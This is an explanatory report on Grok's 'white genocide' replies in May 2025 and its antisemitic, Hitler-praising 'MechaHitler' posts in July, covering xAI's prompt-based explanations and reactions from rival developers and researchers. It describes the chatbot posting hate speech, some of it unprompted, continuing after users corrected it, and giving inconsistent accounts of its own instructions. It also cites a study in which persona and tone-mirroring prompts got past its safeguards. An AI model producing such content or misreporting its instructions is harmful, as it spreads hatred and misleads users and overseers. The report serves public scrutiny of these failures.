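# How rival developers and researchers reacted to Grok's extremist outputs in 2025

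## What did Grok post in May and July 2025?

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company. People mainly use it by chatting privately in the Grok app or by tagging @grok in a post on X, Musk's social network, where the account replies publicly. In 2025 that account posted extremist material in two incidents. On 14 May it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, television and many other subjects. On 8 July it posted antisemitic messages, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Executives and researchers at rival AI companies commented publicly on both incidents.

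In 2025, Grok's developer was still xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the combined business became SpaceXAI that August, according to *Grok in August 2026* (2026), a blog post from the shop Basenor.

### How the Grok bot on X builds a reply

Grok runs on a large language model, a program that takes in a block of text, called the prompt, and generates what should come next. The user writes only part of the prompt. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*, a news article about a later version of Grok, lists the other parts: the conversation so far, sometimes "memories" of the user stored in a separate system, and instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, known as the system prompt.

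A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that a chatbot receives before anything the user types. It can tell the chatbot what tone to take, which sources to distrust or which subjects to avoid. Most developers kept theirs secret in 2025, according to the *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), in which experts grade AI companies on safety for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The Verge's article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* names xAI and Anthropic as two of the few large companies to publish them.

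The Grok bot on X uses more text than an ordinary chat does. When someone types "@grok" in a post, often with a short question such as "is this accurate?", xAI's software combines the bot's system prompt, which differs from the app's, with the post and the thread around it. The bot can also search X and the web, and the software adds the results to the same block of text. The model then writes an answer, often under 450 characters, which appears publicly on X.

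*No Grok No*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, collects Grok's output from early July. In one exchange, a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad. Grok said yes and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The post's author could not tell whether someone had steered Grok toward that source or it had just used the first one it found. It is similarly unclear what led to most single replies, because a screenshot shows the answer but not the text that went into it.

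The system prompt affects more replies than the other parts do. A thread affects the replies in that thread, and a bad source affects the answers that draw on it, but xAI's software adds the same system prompt to every request. An employee can edit it without retraining the model or waiting for users to update an app, and the new wording applies from the next request onward. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, says in Czopek's (2025) *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. An employee can reverse an edit just as quickly, but replies that the bot has already posted stay on X until someone deletes them.

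The public bot's prompt does not affect the app, which has its own. *No Grok No* gathered reports in July that the public bot was misbehaving while the private version worked as usual.

### The February 2025 precedent

xAI had already had one public embarrassment over an edited prompt. In February 2025, about a week after the company released its Grok 3 model, X users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation and switched on the setting that displays its reasoning. There they found the instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reproduced. The line apparently sat among the instructions for Grok's search feature, The Decoder (2025) reported, so it acted on the evidence that reached the model. It did not fully work. The answer still described Musk as a "notable contender" for the title.

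Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, responded on X on 23 February that an employee had "pushed the change without asking". He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that xAI reverted the change once users pointed it out, that Musk had no part in it, and that "the system is working as it should". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the last remark in full.

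That reading is generous given Babuschkin's own account, in which one employee could change a live product's instructions without approval and people outside the company noticed first.

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets mistakenly date this episode to February 2024, but the link beside the date leads to Nolan's article of 24 February 2025. The error matters for judging xAI's record because the May incident came less than three months after this one, rather than more than a year.

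### The May incident

For several hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up South Africa whatever people asked it. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok gave a number and then began a paragraph on whether a "white genocide" was taking place in South Africa. Another user asked Grok to put a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite, and it did so but added the same subject at the end. Nolan and Smith (2025) print both replies in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*. CNN's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot brought up ‘white genocide’ in unrelated queries* reports that Grok also raised the subject with a user who had only asked it to talk like a pirate.

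The replies varied. Quartz reports that when asked about the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer's salary, Grok gave a partial answer before changing the subject. Czopek quotes a reply to a question about a pitcher's pay that doesn't mention baseball.

"White genocide" is the claim that white people, in this case white farmers in South Africa, are being deliberately exterminated. Far-right groups have promoted it for years. No evidence supports it. Nolan and Smith point out that South African police data suggest farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive. The subject was in the news that week because President Trump had announced on Monday that a first group of white South Africans had arrived in the United States to escape what he called genocide.

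Many of Grok's replies did not endorse the claim, but described it as disputed and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. At least one reply, which Quartz quotes, stated that Grok had instructions to accept the genocide as real. A chatbot's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without having the facts. Still, Grok brought up the topic where it did not belong and often did not endorse the claim, which is roughly what one would expect if a new instruction conflicted with the model's usual answers.

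Most of the replies had disappeared by Wednesday afternoon, according to The Daily Beast, and xAI had removed nearly all of them by Thursday morning, according to Quartz. On 15 May xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes the statement, in which xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company promised to post Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A Chinese developer's post, *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), reproduced the new prompt repository with the date 16 May. The repository had separate files for the chat assistant and the bot on X.

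Also in mid-May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that people can manipulate numbers for political ends. Czopek classes that reply as Holocaust denial. It attracted less attention than the South African material, but it shows that the account posted antisemitic content before July.

### The July incident

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. On 21 June he asked X users to send in things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which xAI would use for training. Some replies were false, including a claim that second-hand smoke does not exist. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference.

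Over that holiday weekend, xAI also added two lines to Grok's published system prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on language models, includes that last condition in *Grok 4* (Willison, 2025), but some press accounts left it out.

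Grok's replies first became partisan. *No Grok No* records an exchange about Democrats and then a thread on Hollywood, in which a user's leading questions moved the bot from complaints about "forced diversity" to the influence of Jewish studio executives. On Tuesday 8 July the replies got far worse. An account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently invented by a troll, had mocked children who died when floods hit a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok linked the surname to hatred of white people and repeated a stock phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. In another reply it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robot Hitler in an old video game.

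Besides attacking Jews, Grok insulted a Polish leader in crude terms and threatened the Turkish president in verse, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025). *No Grok No* relays a complaint that the bot was publishing violent sexual fantasies about members of the public. CBS News reported that when several users told the bot it had identified the wrong person as Steinberg, it admitted the mistake but kept making antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

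Users provoked some of Grok's extremist posts, but not all of them. *No Grok No* accepts that people picked out the worst examples and partly engineered them, and warns that a post can carry hidden instructions that don't appear in a screenshot. It also says that "proclaiming itself MechaHitler" slightly overstates what happened, since the name seems to have come up when a user pressed the bot to choose between two offensive labels. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that in some cases the Nazi references came without any prompting. Anyone on X can address the bot, so it has to cope with people who want it to fail.

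X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complained, and the posts started to come down the same day, according to Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025). xAI later said, in a statement copied on the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies*, that it disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. Users saw the bot answer with images and no text, according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025). That evening the bot's account announced that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* (2025) noted at the time that neither X nor xAI had explained whether any such barrier existed before.

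xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. It blamed an update that had brought outdated instructions back into use, and said the update had been live for 16 hours.

Grok 3 was the model behind the bot on 8 July. xAI's apology does not name the model, but Willison identifies it as Grok 3, and Czopek reports that Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 the next day. Nobody outside xAI can say whether the company had also retrained Grok 3 shortly before 4 July, though users quoted in *No Grok No* suspected from Musk's posts that it had.

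Grok 4 is easy to confuse with its predecessor, the subject of the "MechaHitler" meme, because most of the later criticism from other developers concerned Grok 4. xAI released that model without a system card, the report on safety tests that developers usually publish with a new model. Grok 4 also called itself "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname. A second post by Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation from mid-July that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor. xAI changed the prompt again to stop it.

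### Timeline, February to July 2025

Eastern time runs three hours ahead of the Pacific times that xAI gives.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Babuschkin confirms that an employee told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump; xAI has reverted the line | The Volokh Conspiracy |
| 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific | Someone alters the bot's prompt, by xAI's account; "white genocide" replies follow for several hours | 404 Media |
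| 15 May | xAI blames an "unauthorized modification" and promises to publish its prompts | Czopek |
| 21 June | Musk asks X users for "politically incorrect" training material | Czopek |
| 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok; xAI edits the public prompt over the weekend | Czopek |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific | The update that xAI later blames goes live | Engadget |
| 8 July, morning Pacific | xAI notices "undesired responses" and starts to investigate | *Groks instructies* |
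| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. Pacific | xAI disables the bot on X | *Groks instructies* |
| 8 July, about 4 p.m. Pacific | The Grok account announces the removal of posts | Czopek |
| 9 July | Musk calls Grok "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches Grok 4 that night | Czopek; Willison |
| 11–12 July | xAI apologises late on Friday night; Willison notes its explanation on the Saturday | Engadget; Willison |

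## What did xAI say had gone wrong, and does its account hold up?

xAI blamed faulty instructions both times. In May, by its account, someone edited the Grok bot's system prompt without permission. In July a software update put old instructions back into use. Both explanations are plausible and outsiders can confirm parts of each, but both rest on xAI's own investigations, of which the company published only the conclusions.

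### The edit of 14 May

In its May statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI said that an edit to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. The company said that whoever made the edit had bypassed its code review for prompt changes.

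Grok's behaviour fits this explanation well. A bad instruction in the system prompt should affect replies on any topic and persist after users correct the bot. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) relays CNBC's finding that users repeatedly told the bot it was off topic, and that it apologised and went straight back to discussing South Africa. A hostile thread or a bad source would not cause that across hundreds of unrelated conversations. But the posts can't show that the edit was unauthorised, because an edit that xAI's management had approved would have produced the same replies.

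Grok's descriptions of its own instructions are weak evidence of what those instructions were. The Decoder's article includes a screenshot, shared by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, of Grok's version of its temporary prompt, which includes an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". Grok can sometimes reproduce its prompt accurately, as it did in February, but readers can't check this version without the original, and xAI has not released the wording of the May edit.

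If the screenshot is accurate, it might also explain why Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll on 15 May. The Decoder suggests that a general instruction to doubt established accounts also affected its answers about the Holocaust. xAI had not said whether the two were connected.

xAI also left out who made the edit and why. Gizmodo noticed that the company did not even call the person an employee, and guessed that it might have been Musk. On 13 May he had shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road, with the comment "So many crosses". The post he was sharing claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. The "white genocide" replies began the next day. Musk was about to land in Qatar at the time of the edit, and it was early afternoon there, so the odd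 hour in California doesn't rule him out.

This is suggestive, but Gizmodo says it has no proof and that staff might have wanted to bias the bot in their boss's favour. The crosses episode gives a motive that several people at xAI could have shared. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, a summary of a later newspaper analysis, attributes the edit to an unnamed staffer who acted alone.

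A prompt edit very probably caused the May incident, but xAI may have other ways of steering Grok. The Decoder reported that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that further training or some control on xAI's servers was responsible. When someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls, co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point".

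### The update of 7 July

xAI's explanation of the July incident is much more detailed. The company posted it from the Grok account as a thread on X. Engadget reproduces most of the technical part, and The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) has the opening.

xAI said the trouble started at about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July with an update to "an upstream code path", software that handles a request before it reaches the model. The update added to Grok's input a block of instructions that xAI had retired but evidently not deleted. The instructions were to mention any news or backstory related to a post, avoid obvious remarks, and give no links or citations. They also described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for bluntly unconcerned with what others think.

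Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the fault went away. They blamed three lines in Grok's instructions: a statement that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and another to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

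These instructions could combine to produce hateful replies. A bot instructed to match the tone of a thread will copy the tone of hateful posts. The instruction to engage discourages refusals, which are rarely engaging, and the line about offending people removes another reason to hold back. Each bad reply then becomes part of the thread for the next request. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's own account of this, in which the bot came to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings".

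The times xAI gave are consistent. The period from 11 p.m. to the shutdown at 3:13 p.m. is a little over 16 hours, as xAI said, and it includes the "Cindy Steinberg" and Hitler replies of 8 July. We have only xAI's own statements that the update happened, what it attached and what the ablations found. The wording xAI blamed is missing from the prompt repository. xAI also quotes one of the lines loosely, as an instruction to "follow the tone and context", which does not match the text it lists. That is probably just careless writing, but it is odd in an explanation that depends on a few exact phrases.

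xAI also didn't say why retired instructions were still in the code. Nor did it say whether the update had gone through the behaviour tests that it describes, in the same statement, as its standard procedure.

### What "independent of the underlying language model" can mean

xAI wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". In plain terms, the company was claiming that the fault lay in the text it sent to the model, and that the same model was safe elsewhere. It added that the problem had affected no other service built on Grok. Users' reports that the private app was behaving normally support this.

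The claim does not rule out the model as a cause, however. The deprecated instructions don't mention Jews or Hitler. The antisemitism came either from posts the bot was reading or from the model's training, and the model turned it into praise of Hitler. A model with firmer training might have responded to the same instructions with rude jokes. If xAI's ablations worked as described, they show that the posts would not have happened without those lines, but not that any model given them would have written such posts. Testing that would require running the lines and the threads through other models, or through an earlier version of Grok 3, and xAI reported no such comparison. The claim also leaves open whether xAI had retrained Grok 3 shortly before 4 July.

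There is some evidence that the weakness was older and broader than the update. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations involving the Grok bot between March and early October 2025. They found that it generally withstood direct abuse, but that users could get past its safeguards by giving it a persona or getting it to mirror their tone. The 16 hours of the update are a tiny part of that period. So the deprecated instructions probably aggravated a tendency that the bot already had. (The study can't say how much of the tendency lies in the model and how much in xAI's prompts, because it looks at the bot as the public met it.)

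Grok's own replies don't help settle what went wrong either. On 8 July it credited Musk with removing its "woke filters", according to the headline of Belanger (2025), *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. Around 6 p.m. Eastern that day, according to Czopek, the account blamed "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts what xAI said three days later. After the apology, it told users that "deprecated code" had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", which repeats the company's statement.

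### The instruction xAI had published

The rival explanation is that Grok was following xAI's public instruction to be provocative. xAI added the line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims that are "well substantiated" at 7:01 p.m. Eastern on Sunday 6 July, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, an article from The Verge. That was about 31 hours before the update that xAI blames.

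Several people connected the line to Grok's behaviour at the time. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI's abilities and dangers, linked it to Grok's partisan answers in an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That article appeared on the morning of 8 July and doesn't mention Hitler. Belanger reported the same day that the immigration-policy analyst Aaron Reichlin-Melnick had suggested a link between the line and the antisemitic posts.

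The best outside evidence that such lines matter is a New York Times analysis, summarised by The Decoder. Reporters gave Grok xAI's system prompts from different dates and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but blamed the left when given the 6 July prompt. A version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers. So a few lines can shift Grok's politics quickly. But answering survey questions is very different from replying in a thread full of trolls, and the test doesn't show that the published line leads to praise of Hitler.

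xAI's own findings make the rival explanation harder to dismiss. One of the three lines it blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The line it had published a day earlier told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The main difference is the condition that the claims be well substantiated, and a model that is copying the tone of an extremist thread may not apply that condition very well. If the retired line did harm, the published one could hardly have been irrelevant. Yet xAI did not mention the published line in its apology or say whether the ablations had covered it.

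The dates also cast doubt on xAI's account. *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) reported antisemitic material on 6 July. MobileSyrup reproduces a Grok post dated 7 July that refers to the "heated debate" over its remarks about Hollywood. As recently as June, according to eWeek, Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" of the media as antisemitic. Chatbots give different answers to the same question, and Belanger notes that users were testing Grok after Musk's announcement to see what had changed, so more people were looking for bad answers. But an update on the night of 7 July can't have caused replies that appeared before it.

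The published line may also have come too late to explain the first of those replies, which would weaken the critics' case. Berkowitz (2025), in *Inside Elon Musk's Grok*, dates the start of the Hollywood exchange to Saturday 5 July, a day before xAI posted the line. If that is right, something else prompted the exchange. It could have been whatever Musk meant on 4 July when he said xAI had "improved" Grok, another change that xAI never published, or a user's leading questions.

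Grok's outputs probably worsened in two stages, gradually over the weekend and then sharply on 8 July. The deprecated instructions explain the sharp change better than the published line does, because Grok had been running with the published line for more than a day before it began recommending Hitler. However, the deprecated instructions can't explain the gradual change over the weekend. How much the published line contributed to the sharp change remains contested, and eWeek reports several other prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday, which make the causes even harder to separate.

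### Posts that nobody provoked

Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI likewise said the bot had echoed extremist users. According to a TechCrunch report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the historian Angus Johnston wrote on Bluesky that these explanations were "easily falsified". He said Grok had started some of the antisemitic exchanges itself. Engadget also reported that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted.

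This is a serious problem for Musk's version, because compliance can't explain a remark that nobody asked for. Compliance also fits poorly with Grok's response when users objected, which was to admit its mistake about "Steinberg" and then continue making antisemitic comments.

xAI's fuller account survives the objection better. The bot can search X, so extremist posts could have reached the model without appearing in the thread, and CBS News reports that users thought it was drawing on far-right troll accounts. A line that encourages Grok to offend people could also act on an innocent thread. An unprovoked post therefore counts against the idea that the bot merely echoed its users, but not against the idea that bad instructions were to blame. To settle any single case one would need the whole input behind the reply, which only xAI could have kept.

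### The line's removal and return

xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line late on 8 July, Belanger reports. The company had switched the bot off that afternoon, and it deleted the deprecated instructions after tracing the fault to them. Both suspected causes therefore disappeared at around the same time, and the end of the posts doesn't tell us which one mattered.

According to the Times analysis, xAI gave Grok new instructions on 11 July, including one not to "blindly trust" mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Reports from that week seem to conflict. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found this permission in the published prompt for Grok 4, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI had just removed it. This is probably because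 xAI keeps separate prompts for separate versions and reporters checked different ones. The Decoder (2025) found that the permission was gone from Grok 3's prompt but present in Grok 4's.

xAI may have restored the line because it had traced the fault to other instructions, or because it wanted the political effect and accepted the risk. Restoring it was also not a fair test of the line, because Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3 by then. A fair test would run Grok 3 on the threads of 8 July with the published line in place and the deprecated instructions removed. xAI said that it had simulated those threads to check its repair, but it gave no results and did not say which prompt it had used.

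## How did rival executives and outside researchers react in May 2025?

xAI did not explain the "white genocide" replies until the night of Thursday 15 May, having ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The first people to react therefore had little to go on except Grok's posts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a joke. The more useful responses came from academics and writers, and most of them worried less about what Grok had said than about how easily its owner could make it say something without telling anyone.

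### Graham's worry and Altman's joke

Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote on X that Grok's outbursts looked like "buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". He hoped they had not come from a patch, and wrote that it would be "really bad" if widely used AIs "got editorialized on the fly by ...". Nolan and Smith included the post in their article on Thursday morning, before xAI commented.

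Graham's guess about the patch was close, if xAI's later account of an edited prompt is right. His worry doesn't depend on the patch being buggy or the subject being racial. It would also apply to an edit that worked smoothly and slanted Grok's answers on tax policy.

Altman reposted Graham's message with a comment. Neowin's *Altman mocks Musk's Grok AI over its sudden 'white genocide' obsession* (2025) reproduces both in full. Altman began as if he were serious, saying that this could have happened in many ways and that he was sure xAI would "provide a full and transparent explanation soon". He then imitated Grok, writing that the matter could only be properly understood "in the context of white genocide in South Africa". He called himself an AI programmed to be "maximally truth seeking", which is how Musk advertises Grok, and broke off in the middle of the word "instructions".

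Altman's post mocked a competitor and offered no technical finding or proposal. He and Musk had founded OpenAI together and later fallen out, and by May 2025 they were fighting in court as well as in the market. The post also didn't mention that an unannounced update to OpenAI's own ChatGPT in April had made it flatter users excessively, as Casey Newton recalled in *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, an edition of Platformer, his newsletter on technology companies.

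Altman's sarcastic prediction was about half right, since xAI did give an explanation that night, but not a full one.

Altman seems to be the only head of a rival developer who commented publicly on the May incident. Searches turn up no statement about it from Anthropic, Google or Meta. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, offered a theory of what had gone wrong, but he was speaking for himself. The three companies may have had nothing to add, or may have been reluctant to draw attention to how they edit their own chatbots.

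### Working out the cause from Grok's replies

404 Media asked two computer scientists to speculate about the cause while xAI was still silent. Both pointed to the system prompt.

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said that it is surprisingly hard to make a language model adopt one person's ideology quickly. Even a well-meant correction, such as stopping a model from telling people to eat one stone a day, would take a lot of time and technical effort, he said. Adding text in front of every user's question is much easier, and he thought someone at xAI had done that. He argued that a subtler change to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, should have affected only questions related to South Africa, but Grok was ignoring questions about other topics. A subtler change would also have taken much longer, and this one looked rushed.

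Mark Riedl, director of Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, added that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these contradict other instructions from the company or the user. He said that if that had happened, xAI had released the change without enough testing.

Riedl described another possibility, which weakens Guzdial's first reason. xAI might have fine-tuned Grok, either by training the finished model further on a small set of new examples or by scoring its answers and training it towards the high-scoring ones. Fine-tuning can cause over-fitting, where the model applies a newly learned pattern far too widely. An over-fitted Grok could also have brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, so the irrelevance of the replies doesn't by itself show that the fault lay in the prompt. Guzdial's point about haste is stronger. The replies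 also stopped within hours, which fits a prompt edit, though xAI could instead have switched back to an older version of the model.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo she had taken at the Westminster dog show and asking, "is this true?" Grok answered that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial. In an interview reported by Cheddar, a news outlet, she said that someone had clearly "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear more often than intended. Her evidence was that chatbot answers normally vary a lot, while Grok kept making nearly identical points.

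"Hard-coded" is a little too strong if it means that xAI had written the replies in advance. Their wording varied, and one was in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks. A standing instruction would explain why the replies made the same points in different words. Golbeck's experiment was only one exchange, but it was useful because her question had nothing to do with South Africa.

### The prompt that Grok supplied

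Tufekci posted a screenshot of Grok's supposed prompt on 14 May, soon after the replies appeared. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, quotes a passage telling Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, and to reflect this view in its responses "even if the query is unrelated".

That wording would explain nearly everything people had seen, including why Grok hedged so much. Tufekci thought xAI had meant the instruction for one subject but had written it so that it covered queries in general. She also warned that Grok might have invented the text.

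The close fit is a reason for caution. Landymore notes that in one conversation Grok cited users' posts and press reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. Grok could therefore have written an instruction to match what it had read about its malfunction. Its answers were also inconsistent. It told Nolan and Smith that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative, but it answered no when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote "white genocide", according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

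Fraser, the Meta data scientist, didn't think the text was genuine either, though he thought it described roughly what had happened. He believed the instruction had gone to a second AI system that users never see. This system would search the web and X and write a "Post Analysis", which xAI's software would then add to Grok's input. His evidence was that Grok had mentioned a Post Analysis in several replies. If he was right, a user who extracted Grok's system prompt would find nothing wrong with it, because the slant would come from the analysis.

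This theory also rests on Grok's descriptions of itself, so it is not much better supported than the text it was meant to replace. xAI said the next day that the bot's prompt had been changed, which seems closer to the simple version. Still, Fraser had noticed that a company can steer a chatbot through text outside its system prompt. In July xAI blamed a broadly similar mechanism, saying that software upstream of the model had added old instructions to Grok's input.

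### The comparison with Golden Gate Claude

Riedl and Newton both compared Grok with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's chatbot that the company had made artificially obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10, and it responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

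Anthropic did this without writing an instruction. Its researchers first found the parts of the model's internal activity that represent the bridge, which Newton loosely calls digital "neurons", and then amplified them. Newton described this as a more controlled approach, and much more laborious than editing a prompt. (He discloses at the top of the column that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

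The word "controlled" fits Anthropic's method better than its result. Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, just as Grok brought up "white genocide", so it is another counterexample to Guzdial's argument that a change inside the model would affect only relevant questions. The main difference is that Anthropic announced the change and named the chatbot after the bridge, whereas xAI's users had to work out for themselves that something had changed.

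Drawing on the comparison, Riedl said that if xAI had altered Grok's internal handling of the concept of white genocide, it could not have been an accident, and that he "wouldn't put it past certain individuals" to demand it. He had no evidence that xAI had done this.

Newton concluded from the two chatbots that models in general end up expressing what their makers tell them to, whatever values they pick up from their training data. He expected later interventions to be subtler and more personalised, and he did not confine the criticism to xAI. He cited the software writer Drew Breunig, who had found many "hotfixes" in a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude. These were short passages that Anthropic had inserted to correct problems discovered after release. In one, Anthropic told Claude that Donald Trump was president, which its training data was too old to include. Newton considered that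 harmless, but he was more concerned about changes such as Google's update of Gemini 2.5 Pro that May, which improved the model's coding but, according to some early testers, made it worse at other tasks.

These examples are much milder than the Grok edit, and a correction about who is president is hardly propaganda. But in every case, users can't easily tell when a company has changed the product or what else the change has affected.

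### DiResta's proposals

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, had the most concrete suggestions. Her piece *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* starts with an earlier scandal at Google. In February 2024, the company's Gemini image generator produced images of Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope. Users who asked for male popes or white Founding Fathers still got altered images, which suggested that something between the request and the result was overriding their instructions. Google had apparently been trying to avoid the opposite bias, such as showing only men when someone asked for lawyers.

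Musk attacked Google at the time for what he called "racist, anti-civilizational programming". DiResta argued that someone had now done with Grok what Musk had accused Google of doing, imposing a political position on users who hadn't asked for it. She also noted that the Google executive in charge of Gemini had paused the feature, explained the fault and apologised, whereas Musk had not directly acknowledged Grok's replies when she wrote, although he was posting daily about South African politics and a video game.

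DiResta did not ask for a neutral chatbot. She thought that owners would always build some values into their systems, and that the public should be able to see which ones. She listed three measures:

- Developers should make system prompts visible and keep a record of each version.
- They should disclose when they have manually adjusted a model's behaviour after training, for instance in response to the news, a regulator or an executive.
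- They should keep audit trails for outputs.

She had drafted this before xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts. In a note she added just before sending it out, she wrote that the promise could be a good thing or could be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

The first measure is the easiest to adopt, but in November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still recorded no transparency on system prompts for the most advanced systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Even Anthropic's log of prompt changes did not cover the version of Claude it sells to software developers, and its published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

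Her second measure goes further because it would cover changes that never appear in a prompt. It also depends on the company's honesty, since outsiders would struggle to find an undisclosed adjustment. She did not elaborate on the third. Presumably it would mean keeping the full input behind each reply, which would have let someone check Tufekci's text and Fraser's theory in a few minutes.

### Control by the owner

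Three days later, Tufekci (2025) returned to the incident in a New York Times article, *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind*, and treated it as a problem of concentrated power. If a change to a secret system prompt was responsible, a single engineer could affect what millions of people believed to be true. Golbeck had said much the same in her interview, arguing that it was "awfully easy" for those in charge to manipulate the version of truth a chatbot gives, and that people wrongly treat chatbots as judges of what is true.

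In *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled warning in mid-February that Musk would try to use Grok to manipulate people's thoughts. He admitted that part of his evidence had been poor. He had relied on a screenshot Musk posted of Grok giving a very biased opinion of a news site, and he now suspected that Musk had faked it.

Hateful output mattered to these critics, though many of Grok's replies did not endorse the genocide claim. Their main objection was that someone could secretly change a widely used source of information, and they noticed this time only because the change was so clumsy. Newton quoted the writer Max Read, who saw some good in that. Read argued that people might be in awe of an AI that seems to work like magic, but once they know its owner controls it, they can treat it with the same suspicion as a newspaper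 or cable channel.

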